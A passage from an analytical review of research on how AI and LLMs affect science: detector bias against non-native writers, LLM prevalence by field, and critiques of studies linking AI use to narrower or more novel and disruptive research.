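Early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders (recounted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. The manuscripts were written between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake.

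| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | After editing by a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen threshold, so the extreme results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned version could perform. The effect of editing is more informative, because the same human corrections made some detectors rate the text as more likely to be AI-written and others as less likely, although the authors and the content hadn't changed. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how much worse non-native writers fare. One of its authors also works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

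If a detector flags non-native English writers too often, the papers it labels as AI-assisted will include too many from countries such as China and South Korea. Larrègue and Gingras found that disruption scores differ greatly between countries, so a difference between countries could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Marker-word estimates avoid some of this problem because researchers can compare each group's recent papers with its earlier ones. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from mostly English-speaking countries. The real gap may be smaller because, as Kobak and colleagues suggest, native speakers may be better at noticing and removing words typical of LLMs.

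### Disclosures, surveys and what nobody can see

Disclosures would show which papers used AI, but few authors make them. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found disclosures in two. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 medical articles and flagged 195. Only 15 of the 7,251 included a disclosure that an LLM was used for writing. The detector flagged six of those 15, so it either missed most of the articles known to have used an LLM or did not detect light editing.

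Surveys show much more AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. Researchers can also use surveys to ask about help with ideas and code, but they usually can't match the answers to particular papers.

| Method | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for titles and abstracts | AI methods that authors mention there | AI methods they don't mention, and help with writing, ideas, code or literature search |
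| AI terms plus citations | AI methods that authors name or cite | AI they neither name nor cite |
| Marker words | Writing and editing across a collection | Which papers used AI, and help that leaves no trace in the prose |
| Share of machine-like text | Substantial rewriting | Light editing, text the author has rewritten, and help with ideas, code or literature search |
| Disclosures | Any use that authors declare | Most use |
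| Surveys and chat logs | Ideas, code and literature search as well as writing | Which papers came out of it |

Methods that detect AI use from a paper's prose can label scientists in nearly the opposite way from what a study of novelty needs. They will probably count a scientist as a non-user if she gets her research question from a chatbot but writes the paper herself, and they may count a colleague as a user if he only asked a chatbot to smooth his English.

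### Prevalence by field

The estimates below measure different things. If an LLM rewrites a fifth of the sentences in every paper, 20% of sentences are LLM-modified but 100% of papers are LLM-assisted.

| Papers | Period | What the share counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, full papers | December 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM use | 89% |
| Biomedicine, abstracts | December 2025 | Abstracts with signs of LLM use | 68% |
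| Computer science, abstracts | September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science, abstracts | September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 18.0% |
| *Nature* and 14 related journals, abstracts | September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 8.9% |
| Mathematics, abstracts | September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 7.7% |

The first two rows are from Holzwarth and colleagues and the rest from Liang and colleagues. The 2024 figures are probably well out of date, since the biomedical estimate for abstracts rose from 31% for 2024 to 68% by December 2025. The ranking of fields may have stayed accurate for longer. In Bekkerman and colleagues' data, which run to 2025, vocabulary changed most in computer science and least in mathematics.

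*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied two methods to computer science papers from 2023 to 2025. They gave similar estimates of LLM-generated content: 14.0% and 11.4% for ordinary papers, and 21.4% and 20.0% for reviews. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on the text, so they could share some errors.

AI use also varies between sections of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues compared biomedical passages of equal length from December 2025 and found signs of LLM use in 68% of discussion passages but only 32% of methods passages. A study based only on abstracts will therefore miss some authors who used AI, and one based on whole papers will count some who used it only slightly.

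### When almost every author uses AI

As AI use spreads, the base-rate problem shifts from false flags, which hardly matter any more, to missed AI papers, which make up a growing share of the unflagged group. The table uses the same hypothetical detector as before, which finds 85% of AI papers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| Papers that used AI | Flagged papers that used AI | Unflagged papers that used AI | Share of a real difference that remains |
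|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 56% | 0.1% | 56% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 93% |
| 50% | 99% | 13% | 86% |
| 89% | 99.9% | 55% | 45% |

The last column is the second minus the third. When 89% of papers use AI, more than half of the papers classified as not using it actually did, and the measured difference between the two groups is less than half the real one. The detector worked best when the share of papers using AI was in the middle of the range, which biomedicine passed through in about two years.

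Even with a perfect detector, the few remaining non-users would be an unusual comparison group. In 2025, an estimated 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea showed signs of LLM use, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom, so a comparison of users with non-users would partly compare South Korea with the United Kingdom. Researchers can compare heavy use with light use instead, but scores based on prose measure only how much of the writing an LLM changed.

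## Studies of research that uses AI as a method

Hao and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* study is the main evidence that AI narrows science. Other large studies link AI to greater novelty or disruption. None of these studies shows what AI has done to science as a whole.

### What the *Nature* study found

The study covers six natural sciences: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. AI-augmented papers received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Scientists who used AI published more, were cited more, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner than scientists who did not. Their teams had 1.33 fewer people on average, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists.

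The contraction in knowledge extent appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The most-cited 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations.

In the first preprint, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the classifier flagged far more papers, and some results were quite different.

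| Result | First preprint | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Papers flagged as AI-augmented | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| Papers per scientist, AI users compared with others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Citations per scientist, AI users compared with others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| Time saved before leading a project | About 4 years | 1.37 years |
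| Knowledge extent of AI papers | 4.96% lower | 4.63% lower |
| Follow-on engagement with AI papers | 24.4% lower | 22% lower |
| Gini coefficient, AI and other papers | 0.753 and 0.684 | 0.754 and 0.690 |

The advantages for individual scientists changed a lot between versions, but the results for groups of papers barely changed, so the contraction is less likely to depend on exactly which papers the classifier flagged. Both versions use the same embedding model and the same formula for breadth, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

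The individual advantages are also harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users in their career analysis if they have published an AI-augmented paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. Suppose 1,000 scientists publish 2 papers each, another 1,000 publish 20 each, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. About 15 scientists in the first group and 140 in the second will count as AI users. The users will average 18 papers and the others 10, even though AI has no effect on anyone's output. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they compare scientists with similar early careers, which partly addresses this problem.

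### Follow-on engagement

Hao and colleagues also examined the papers that cite an AI-augmented paper. They wanted to know whether these later papers build on one another or only on the original. For an original paper with n citing papers, they count k, the number of citations among those n papers, and divide it by the largest number possible:

Follow-on engagement = k / (n(n − 1) / 2)

If four papers cite the original, there can be at most six citations among them, so three actual citations would give an engagement of 50%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues describe the result as a star, with later papers all connected to a popular original but not to each other, whereas emerging fields usually look more like a web. They call the papers around these stars "lonely crowds".

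The formula itself could produce some or all of this gap, because measured engagement tends to fall as an original receives more citations. Suppose 11 papers cite an original, and each cites one of the other ten on average. That makes 11 citations out of a possible 55, or 20%. If 21 papers cite the original and each still cites one of the others on average, there are 21 citations out of a possible 210, or 10%, so measured engagement halves even though citing habits haven't changed. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year, so a fair test needs to compare originals with equal numbers of citations. The formula doesn't adjust for this difference.

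Another result is evidence against narrowing. Hao and colleagues measured the distance from each original paper to the farthest paper that cites it, and found that these "paper families" spread 3.46% wider for AI papers. An AI paper therefore seems to be useful to people working on a slightly wider range of topics than an ordinary paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that the contraction doesn't come from the research that individual papers lead to.

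The wider families could also explain the low engagement in a more benign way. A geologist and a cancer researcher who both cite a paper on image classification have little reason to cite each other, and the same would be true if they both cited a paper on a popular statistical method. Low engagement may mean that many unrelated projects have borrowed the same tool, which they can do without changing topic.

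To look for duplicated effort, Hao and colleagues examined 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In about 9% of the pairs, one paper cited the other. The pairs without such a citation were typically 18% farther apart, which fits the idea that they used the earlier work for unrelated purposes. But the closest pairs without a citation were 77% closer than the closest pairs with one. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists sometimes do overlapping work without knowing of each other.

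In that last comparison, there were about ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, so the closest unlinked pairs would probably be closer than the closest linked pairs by chance alone. Duplicate records in the database would also look like very close papers that don't cite each other. And because the comparison is between linked and unlinked pairs, it doesn't directly measure whether AI papers overlap more than others.

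### From AI papers to science as a whole

The abstract of the *Nature* paper states that "AI adoption shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This goes further than the evidence in two ways. The figure describes a distance, not a volume or a number of topics. A 768-dimensional ball that lost 4.63% of its radius would lose practically all of its volume. More importantly, the figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science after AI with science before AI or with what science would have been without it.

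Papers that use AI as a method can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers in a field without making the field narrower. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers spread evenly over 100 topics, and 50 AI papers are then published, ten on each of five existing topics. A random sample of 50 older papers would cover about 40 topics, compared with five for the AI papers. The effect on the field's breadth, which can be measured using topic entropy, depends on what the AI papers replace.

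| What the 50 AI papers do | Topics the field covers | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 |
| Add to the existing papers | 100 | 98.3 |
| Replace 50 papers taken evenly from all topics | 100 | 98.1 |
| Replace every paper on five other topics | 95 | 93.3 |

The last three rows have identical AI papers, which cover five topics. Comparing AI papers with other papers would give much the same result in each of these rows. The field loses topics only in the last row, where the loss comes from what people stopped studying.

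The small share of papers that use AI also limits the likely effect. Knowledge extent is not a simple average, so treating it as one gives only a sense of scale. On that basis, a group that makes up 0.75% of papers and is 4.63% narrower would lower the total by about 0.035%, and AI-augmented papers would have to reach about 22% of the literature to lower it by 1%. Their share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025.

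The effect could be larger than this if AI papers influence people who don't use AI. A famous AI result on protein structure might draw other biologists to proteins, or it might lead them to study something less crowded. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because it treats everyone who doesn't use AI as an unaffected control group.

It is also unclear how unusual a 4.63% gap is. Papers that share any method probably cover less ground than papers that don't. Electron microscopes aren't used to track bird migration, for example, so papers that use them should be narrower than an equal sample of biology papers, and few people would worry about this. AI papers also share vocabulary such as "neural network", which may bring their embeddings closer together even when their subjects differ. Measuring the knowledge extent of papers that use mass spectrometry or gene sequencing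 would show whether AI is more restrictive than those methods.

The dates of the papers may also matter. AI-augmented papers are mostly recent, while the other papers are spread over more of the 45 years. Topics change, so a sample that spans several decades should cover more of them. Hao and colleagues describe drawing their samples by field but not by year. They find a consistent pattern when they look only at the latest period, so dates are unlikely to explain everything. Still, samples matched by year would be a cleaner test.

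### Where the data are

Hao and colleagues examined why scientists use AI more on some topics than others. AI use was related to the amount of available data, but almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. They worry that AI draws effort away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. They also acknowledge that several teams working on the same problem can check one another's results and reach practical solutions sooner.

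This explanation is plausible, but it is consistent with two possibilities. Scientists may be leaving topics with little data to work where AI is useful, as the ten biologists did in the earlier example. Or scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may be adopting AI while everyone else carries on as before. AI papers would be narrower in both cases, but science as a whole would narrow only in the first. Following the same scientists before and after their first AI paper would help distinguish the two cases.

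Hao and colleagues say in their discussion that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI adoption and scientific impact. The same caution should apply to their findings on breadth. Their evidence supports the claim that research using AI is somewhat more clustered than other research in the same fields, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the clustering or that natural science now covers less ground.

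### Studies that found more novelty or disruption

Four studies found that papers using AI score higher on novelty, and two of them found higher disruption as well.

*Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the European Commission, examined about 3 million papers published in 80 fields between 2000 and 2022. Roughly 35% used AI, according to the topic labels in OpenAlex. Among the 1.4 million papers with novelty scores, those that used AI were more novel on all five measures, after adjusting for field, year, number of references and other factors. Their odds of introducing a new word were 8% higher, and their odds of introducing a new pair of phrases were 22% higher. They were also slightly less similar to their closest match among papers from the previous five years.

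A word or phrase counts as new only if at least one later paper uses it. This rule excludes typing errors but lets in brand names. Bianchini and colleagues checked some of the new words by hand, and their examples included the software tools DeepDTA and ClassyFire, as well as Screen4Care. People who build AI tools usually name them, and anyone who uses the tools will repeat the names. Some of these tools are real advances, but a scientist who makes an equally original observation about lichens may have no reason to coin a word for it.

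The results also varied greatly between fields. AI papers scored well on novelty and citations in cancer imaging and drug targets. In project estimation and production rates, they did little better than other papers, or did worse. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that AI helps most where knowledge is fragmented and people struggle to connect it. They chose fields that had adopted AI widely or published a lot, and warn that their results don't represent all of science.

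*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* covers 1.13 million papers from 2004 to 2024, 62% of which used AI. Ding, Lawson and Shapira found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of sources. After statistical adjustment, AI papers were also 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that others reused, but in the raw data, papers without AI introduced new phrases slightly more often.

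Ding, Lawson and Shapira also separated papers by how they used AI. The table shows the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points.

| Use of AI | Top tenth for unusual sources | New phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing AI tool | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adapting an AI model to a problem in the field | 12.0 | 10.2 |

Scientists who apply existing tools seem to gain most of their novelty from citing unusual combinations of sources, while those who adapt a model are more likely to add a new concept. The first effect may be partly automatic. A soil biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite a machine-learning conference alongside soil journals, and that pair is rare in the literature as a whole and can stay rare even if hundreds of soil biologists do the same.

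Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher’s Stone for Science*, used a much larger set of 93.9 million papers from 2000 to 2021. They counted a paper as using AI if its abstract contained one of 25 common AI terms, and about 3% of papers met this test. For each of 19 fields and each year, they compared the median and 90th-percentile scores of AI papers with those of other papers. Novelty, based on unusual pairs of journals, was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for AI papers at both levels. Disruption was 0.4 standard deviations higher at the median but showed no clear difference at the 90th percentile. AI may therefore make typical papers more disruptive without producing more of the most disruptive ones.

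These numbers have some weaknesses. Each field counts equally, so art history has as much influence as medicine. The analysis doesn't control for the length of papers' reference lists, which affects both indicators. The summary table also lists novelty and disruption scores for all 93.9 million papers, although an uncited paper can't have a disruption score. Chen and colleagues may have filled the gaps with a default value. If so, the medians partly reflect how many papers in each group lacked scores.

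One finding from Chen and colleagues comes closer to supporting the worry about narrowing. AI papers cited other fields more often, but spread those citations over fewer fields. Their average entropy was 1.45, compared with 1.97 for papers without AI, or about 2.7 effective fields against 3.9. However, for AI papers, they counted only citations to other AI papers, which come disproportionately from computer science. Some of the concentration therefore results from how they built the citation network.

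*Artificial intelligence use and scientific innovation* found that papers with higher scores for AI use were also more novel and more disruptive, especially in science and engineering. The part of the score based on AI terms was more strongly linked to disruption, and the part based on citations was more strongly linked to novelty. The link with novelty provides little evidence that AI made the ideas more original, because the novelty score is also based on citations and the two measures overlap. The link between AI terms and innovation is more informative, and it grew stronger over time.

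### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement disappears once the measures are lined up.

| Study | Fields | Share of papers using AI | Measure | Result for AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Six natural sciences | 0.75% | Breadth of equal samples | Narrower |
| Bianchini and colleagues | 80 selected fields | About 35% | New words and phrases, distance from earlier papers | More novel |
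| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* | Seven broad areas, including computer science | 62% | Unusual sources, new phrases | More novel |
| Chen and colleagues | 19 fields, from physics to art | 3% | Unusual journal pairs, disruption | More novel, and more disruptive at the median |

The three studies that report more novelty score papers individually, while Hao and colleagues measure the breadth of a group of papers. If soil biologists all cited the same machine-learning conference, their individual papers would get higher novelty scores, but the breadth of the group would fall. None of the other studies measured breadth in this way, and Hao and colleagues did not calculate disruption.

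The studies also differ in the fields they cover. Unlike Hao and colleagues' study, the others in the table include papers that develop AI methods, which can be expected to introduce new terms. Their results may therefore apply less to chemists who use AI than to computer scientists who build it.

The comparison groups also differ. Bianchini and colleagues and Ding, Lawson and Shapira adjust for field and year, which is better than comparing recent AI papers with older papers of every kind. But adjusting for the year can't account for differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may be more likely both to try new tools and to write unusual papers.

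Some evidence suggests that a new AI tool can widen research. Bianchini and colleagues describe a study by Furman and Teodoridis of Microsoft's Kinect, a gaming device whose pattern-recognition software gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. Kinect led to more research, and more diverse research, in computer science and electrical engineering. The study covers only one device in two fields, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows that using AI doesn't inevitably narrow research.

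### Concentration within computer science

AI makes up a larger share of research in computer science than in any other field, so any effect on a whole field should be easiest to see there. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. James Evans, a co-author, also worked on the *Nature* study.

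The researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers shared them. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly, though the citation data are incomplete before 2012. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

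A field's keyword Gini can rise without the field covering fewer topics. If ten keywords appear in ten papers each, the coefficient is zero. Adding ten new keywords that appear in one paper each raises it to 0.41, although the field now has twice as many keywords. Ordinary growth can't easily explain a sudden break after decades of stability, but a burst of new terms might, and Lu and colleagues found one after the transformer appeared.

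Bekkerman and colleagues also found that computer science is becoming less diverse, but they disagree about the timing. In their data, topic diversity fell almost linearly from well before 2022, and the decline slowed slightly after 2021. They attribute the decline to the field concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. Other sciences stayed diverse. The conclusion that computer science has become more concentrated is fairly credible because two groups reached it using different methods. The sharp break in 2017, however, may depend on the measure.

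Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who switched between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 switches, 53.81% were into AI. The rest could all have been out of AI, so its net gain was at least about 70,000 switches. AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year they studied.

Their broadest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas that the next one needs. They treat nouns as ideas and count an idea as active if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. They count an idea as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of active ideas rose toward a higher ceiling than before after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and then fell below that ceiling. The same thing happened after the transformer, but the fall was steeper.

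The higher ceilings matter as much as the falls because they mean that each breakthrough at first gave the field more ideas to work with. Lu and colleagues report that the number of active ideas seems to have started falling again since large language models arrived, but they say the period is too short for a firm conclusion. The latest part of the curve is the least reliable because their data end in December 2025, and an idea's status in 2025 depends partly on papers from 2026.

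They found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, and after cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. The microscopy result suggests that scientists converge on any very successful method, whether or not it uses AI. If so, the worry about AI would be that it produces such methods more often, or in many fields at once.

None of this shows whether AI research displaced other work, since AI's share can also grow through extra papers. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports that AI papers in software engineering rose from 50 out of 382 (13%) in 2018 to 421 out of 769 (55%) in 2025. The number of papers without AI also rose, from 332 to 348.

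Some losses don't show in the totals. At FSE, one of the field's main conferences, the number of papers without AI fell by more than the number of AI papers rose. Research on software requirements and design gained 4.9 AI papers a year and lost 8.1 papers without AI, while research on testing and verification gained both kinds. Nobody can tell from published papers whether AI work crowded out other research or authors submitted less of that research.

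Much of AI's growth may come from new researchers. According to *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), AI-related categories accounted for 70.5% of the growth in computer science preprints between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and nearly all of the field's long-run growth came from an increase in the number of authors. Many people now writing AI papers therefore never left another topic, although some might have chosen another if AI had been less attractive.

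## Studies of the literature since large language models

A soil biologist who uses no AI in her methods can still write her paper with a chatbot, so LLMs could affect far more of the literature than AI-augmented research does. Researchers looked for such effects in four large studies published between December 2025 and November 2026. In two of them, researchers estimated AI use from the wording of papers and tested whether it was related to output, references or disruption. In the other two, researchers measured how papers changed between 2015 and 2025 without trying to identify AI use, so only the timing of a change can connect it to LLMs.

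### More papers and less familiar references

Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They tracked the monthly output of 168,553 authors from January 2022, leaving out the core subfields of AI so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the results. They compared each author's output before and after the first abstract that their detector flagged, and used similar authors without a flagged abstract as a control group.

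After adopting LLMs, authors posted 36.2% more preprints than the control group on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was larger for people who probably write in a second language. On bioRxiv, it was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

The main difficulty is that authors can be counted as adopting an LLM only in a month when they post a paper. Suppose a biologist spends a year in the laboratory without posting a paper, then writes up four in quick succession. If the detector flags the first, her output will seem to jump after adoption even if the LLM saved her no time. The control group fixes this only if its members were equally likely to be starting a productive period. The gap between language groups is harder to explain this way, and is what one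 would expect if LLMs mainly make writing in English easier.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether elaborate writing is still a sign of good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint was published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

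A preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get published, so publication is a crude measure of quality, although Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting. The conference scores don't have this problem, but they cover only one field. Neither measures novelty, since referees can reject original work and accept routine work. The reversal could still affect which ideas get attention. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on the reputations of authors and institutions.

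Kusumegi and colleagues' results on references go against the common fear that chatbots will send everyone to the same famous papers. The researchers used records of 246 million visits to arXiv to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4-based chatbot to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often and opened newer and less-cited documents. The data cover everyone who arrived through Bing, though, whether or not they used the chatbot.

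The reference lists of LLM adopters changed in the same direction. Adopters cited 11.9% more books, though this increase was not statistically significant on SSRN. Their references were also about four and a half months newer and 2.34% less cited, perhaps partly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

Kusumegi and colleagues describe this as a more diverse knowledge base, but none of the three measures captures the range of topics cited. A biologist who used to cite ten classic papers on ten topics, and now cites ten recent papers on protein folding, would look more diverse by the age and popularity of her references. The finding is good evidence that LLM users weren't shifting toward classic papers, at least up to mid-2024, but it doesn't show that they draw on a wider range of subjects.

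### AI-like text and disruption

To study what happens after publication, Yan and Ni estimated the share of text that looks LLM-generated ("AI-like" text) in each of about two million full papers from PubMed Central, published between 2021 and 2024. They then averaged each author's papers by field and year to test whether the same author's papers were more disruptive in years when they contained more AI-like text.

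They used citation windows of 12, 18 and 24 months and the version of the disruption index without R. They measured breadth as the entropy of a paper's references across 26 fields. The table shows their results for the 18-month window. Each number is the predicted difference between text with no AI-like content and text that is entirely AI-like.

| Year of publication | Difference in disruption | Difference in breadth of fields cited |
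|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 |

In 2024, an author whose papers had 20 percentage points more AI-like text than usual would be expected to score about 0.067 higher for disruption. This difference is noticeable but not large, at less than a quarter of the standard deviation that Bornmann and colleagues found for this version of the index in biomedicine.

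The positive link in 2023 and 2024 held up in several checks. It was stronger when Yan and Ni counted only first authors, who usually do most of the writing, and barely changed when they adjusted for team size. They also repeated the analysis on papers with at least five citations, because many papers have very few citations after 18 months and a paper with a single citation can only score +1 or −1.

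#### Changes before ChatGPT

Between 2021 and 2022, the link with disruption rose from −0.165 to −0.002, which is about a third of the total change up to 2024. Almost no papers from those two years could have involved ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of November 2022. Yan and Ni tested for an early change by analyzing 2021 and 2022 on their own, and found a difference of only 0.001. The two analyses include different sets of papers, but that alone doesn't explain why only one shows a large change. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that the change began in 2023 is doubtful.

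#### A score that changes its meaning

The score for AI-like text mostly reflected writing style in 2021, but by 2024 it reflected both style and real LLM use. This change could weaken the link between the score and the breadth of citations even if nobody changed what they cite.

Suppose the score in 2021 mostly detects a general, formal style common in papers that cite many fields, and authors then start using LLMs equally in broad and narrow papers. If style accounts for only 36% of the variance in the score by 2024, the link falls to 36% of its old value, from 1.277 to 0.46. Yan and Ni report 0.455. The 36% was chosen to fit, so the match isn't evidence that this happened, but the example shows that the link could weaken without any change in how scientists use sources.

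In 2024, papers with more AI-like text still drew on more fields than papers with less. Yan and Ni state this in their results, although their opening summary describes the newer work as "built from relatively narrower knowledge inputs".

The same mixing would have moved the link with disruption from −0.165 to about −0.06. It can't explain why the link became positive.

### Could missing references explain the positive link?

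A cited paper with no recorded references always scores 1, but losing even one reference can raise a score. In the earlier example, F is 6 and B is 3, so the score without R is 0.33. If the database loses one reference, and that was the only reference one of the three papers in B shared with the scored paper, that paper moves from B to F and the score rises to 0.56.

Yan and Ni took their citation data from OpenAlex, where missing references are common. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, 64% of its records list no references. Many of these records aren't ordinary research papers, but *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) points out that papers without references are very rare, so gaps on this scale must partly be errors. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that the share of publications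 without recorded references ranged from 37.1% in materials science to 79.3% in the arts.

Partly recorded reference lists are harder to notice. One publication had nine references, but its *OpenAlex* record had only five, and the four missing references included a book. LLM adopters in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues cited more books, so their recorded lists might have more gaps for that reason alone.

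The papers in Yan and Ni's sample probably have more complete reference records than average, because they are recent journal articles from a major archive. Yan and Ni also compare each author's papers with one another, which cancels the error from missing references if the database records all of that author's papers equally badly. Missing references could produce the positive link only if an author's more AI-like papers were missing more references than the author's other papers, and if this difference had grown since 2021.

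The choice of journal could create such a difference. Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, found that missing references in OpenAlex are mainly associated with the prestige of the journal and the institution. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median on both, 57% had no recorded references. An author usually stays at the same institution but may publish in many journals. If she uses an LLM to write extra papers and sends them to less prestigious journals, those papers will tend to have more AI-like text and also more missing references, which raise their disruption scores.

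As a rough calculation, suppose papers with complete references average 0.3 on this version of the index, so losing the whole list adds 0.7. For missing lists alone to produce the 2024 result, an author's papers with 10 percentage points more AI-like text would have to be almost 5 points more likely to have no recorded references. That is a large increase if only 5% of her papers lack references, but more plausible if the extra papers go to journals where half of papers lack them. Partly recorded lists would add to the effect. Missing references therefore probably explain some of the positive link, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

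Gaps in recorded references could also affect Yan and Ni's finding about breadth, because a paper with fewer recorded references will usually seem to draw on fewer fields. If gaps became more common among AI-like papers, those papers would appear both more disruptive and less broad than before, the combination that Yan and Ni interpret as a new way of recombining knowledge.

Lin, Li and Wu report excluding papers without recorded references in their work on the index, but Yan and Ni don't. Yan and Ni also chose not to adjust for the length of reference lists, since this might remove part of what they wanted to measure. This argument is reasonable for references that authors chose to include or leave out, but it doesn't apply to references that the database lost.

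PubMed Central holds the full text of these papers, so researchers could count the references in each article, compare the number with the OpenAlex record, and repeat the analysis on papers with complete records. They could also repeat it on two versions of OpenAlex, from before and after a major update. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that between these versions the number of recorded references for journal articles from 2018 to 2024 grew by 15.3% for the publisher IEEE, 8.0% for Elsevier and only 0.2% for the American Chemical Society. Yan and Ni used a version from March 2026, just after the update. If the older version gives a much stronger link, missing references are part of the explanation.

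A new paper's disruption score could also rise without any errors, because its sources are obscure rather than because it has replaced them. LLM adopters cite slightly less popular papers, according to Kusumegi and colleagues, and later authors are less likely to cite an unpopular paper alongside the new one. The difference in popularity was only 2.34%, so this effect is probably small.

### Passages that resemble recent papers

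In *More of the same*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) measured repetition directly from the text. They searched CORE, a large collection of open-access papers, for eight subjects ranging from astrophysics to psychology. For each subject and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 papers on the same subject from the previous five years. The comparison set stays the same size, so a growing literature can't by itself produce more matches. It could even reduce them, since 3,000 papers are a smaller share of a larger literature.

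They divided the papers into overlapping passages of about 160 words and turned each passage into an embedding. Two passages counted as a match if they met all of these main conditions:

- Their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84.
- They shared at least six specific terms.
- They had no run of five identical words in common.
- Their papers had no author in common and weren't versions of the same paper.

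The rule therefore finds passages that express similar content in different words, not copied sentences.

An average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched recent work between 2015 and 2020, rising to 1.343% by 2025. In a 6,000-word paper, that is an increase from about 26 words to about 81. In 2025, 25.2% of papers had at least one match, and about 5% of the text in those papers matched. Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the rise came mainly from more papers having a match, not from more matching text in each.

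Several checks support the measurement. Comparing bioinformatics papers with climate change papers produced almost no matches, so the method doesn't simply react to academic prose. The figure also rose in three subjects from another collection, Europe PMC, from 1.556% to 2.972%, though its level was different. The researchers could find a citation between the two papers in only 5.3% of matched pairs, so most matches don't come from authors summarizing work they cited.

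The samples are less representative because Doron-Arad and Mossel took the first 300 suitable results for searches such as "medicine", which favored papers that used the search word frequently. Changes in what CORE collects could also affect the trend, although the rise persisted after the researchers adjusted for paper length, search rank and publisher.

#### Repeated text and repeated ideas

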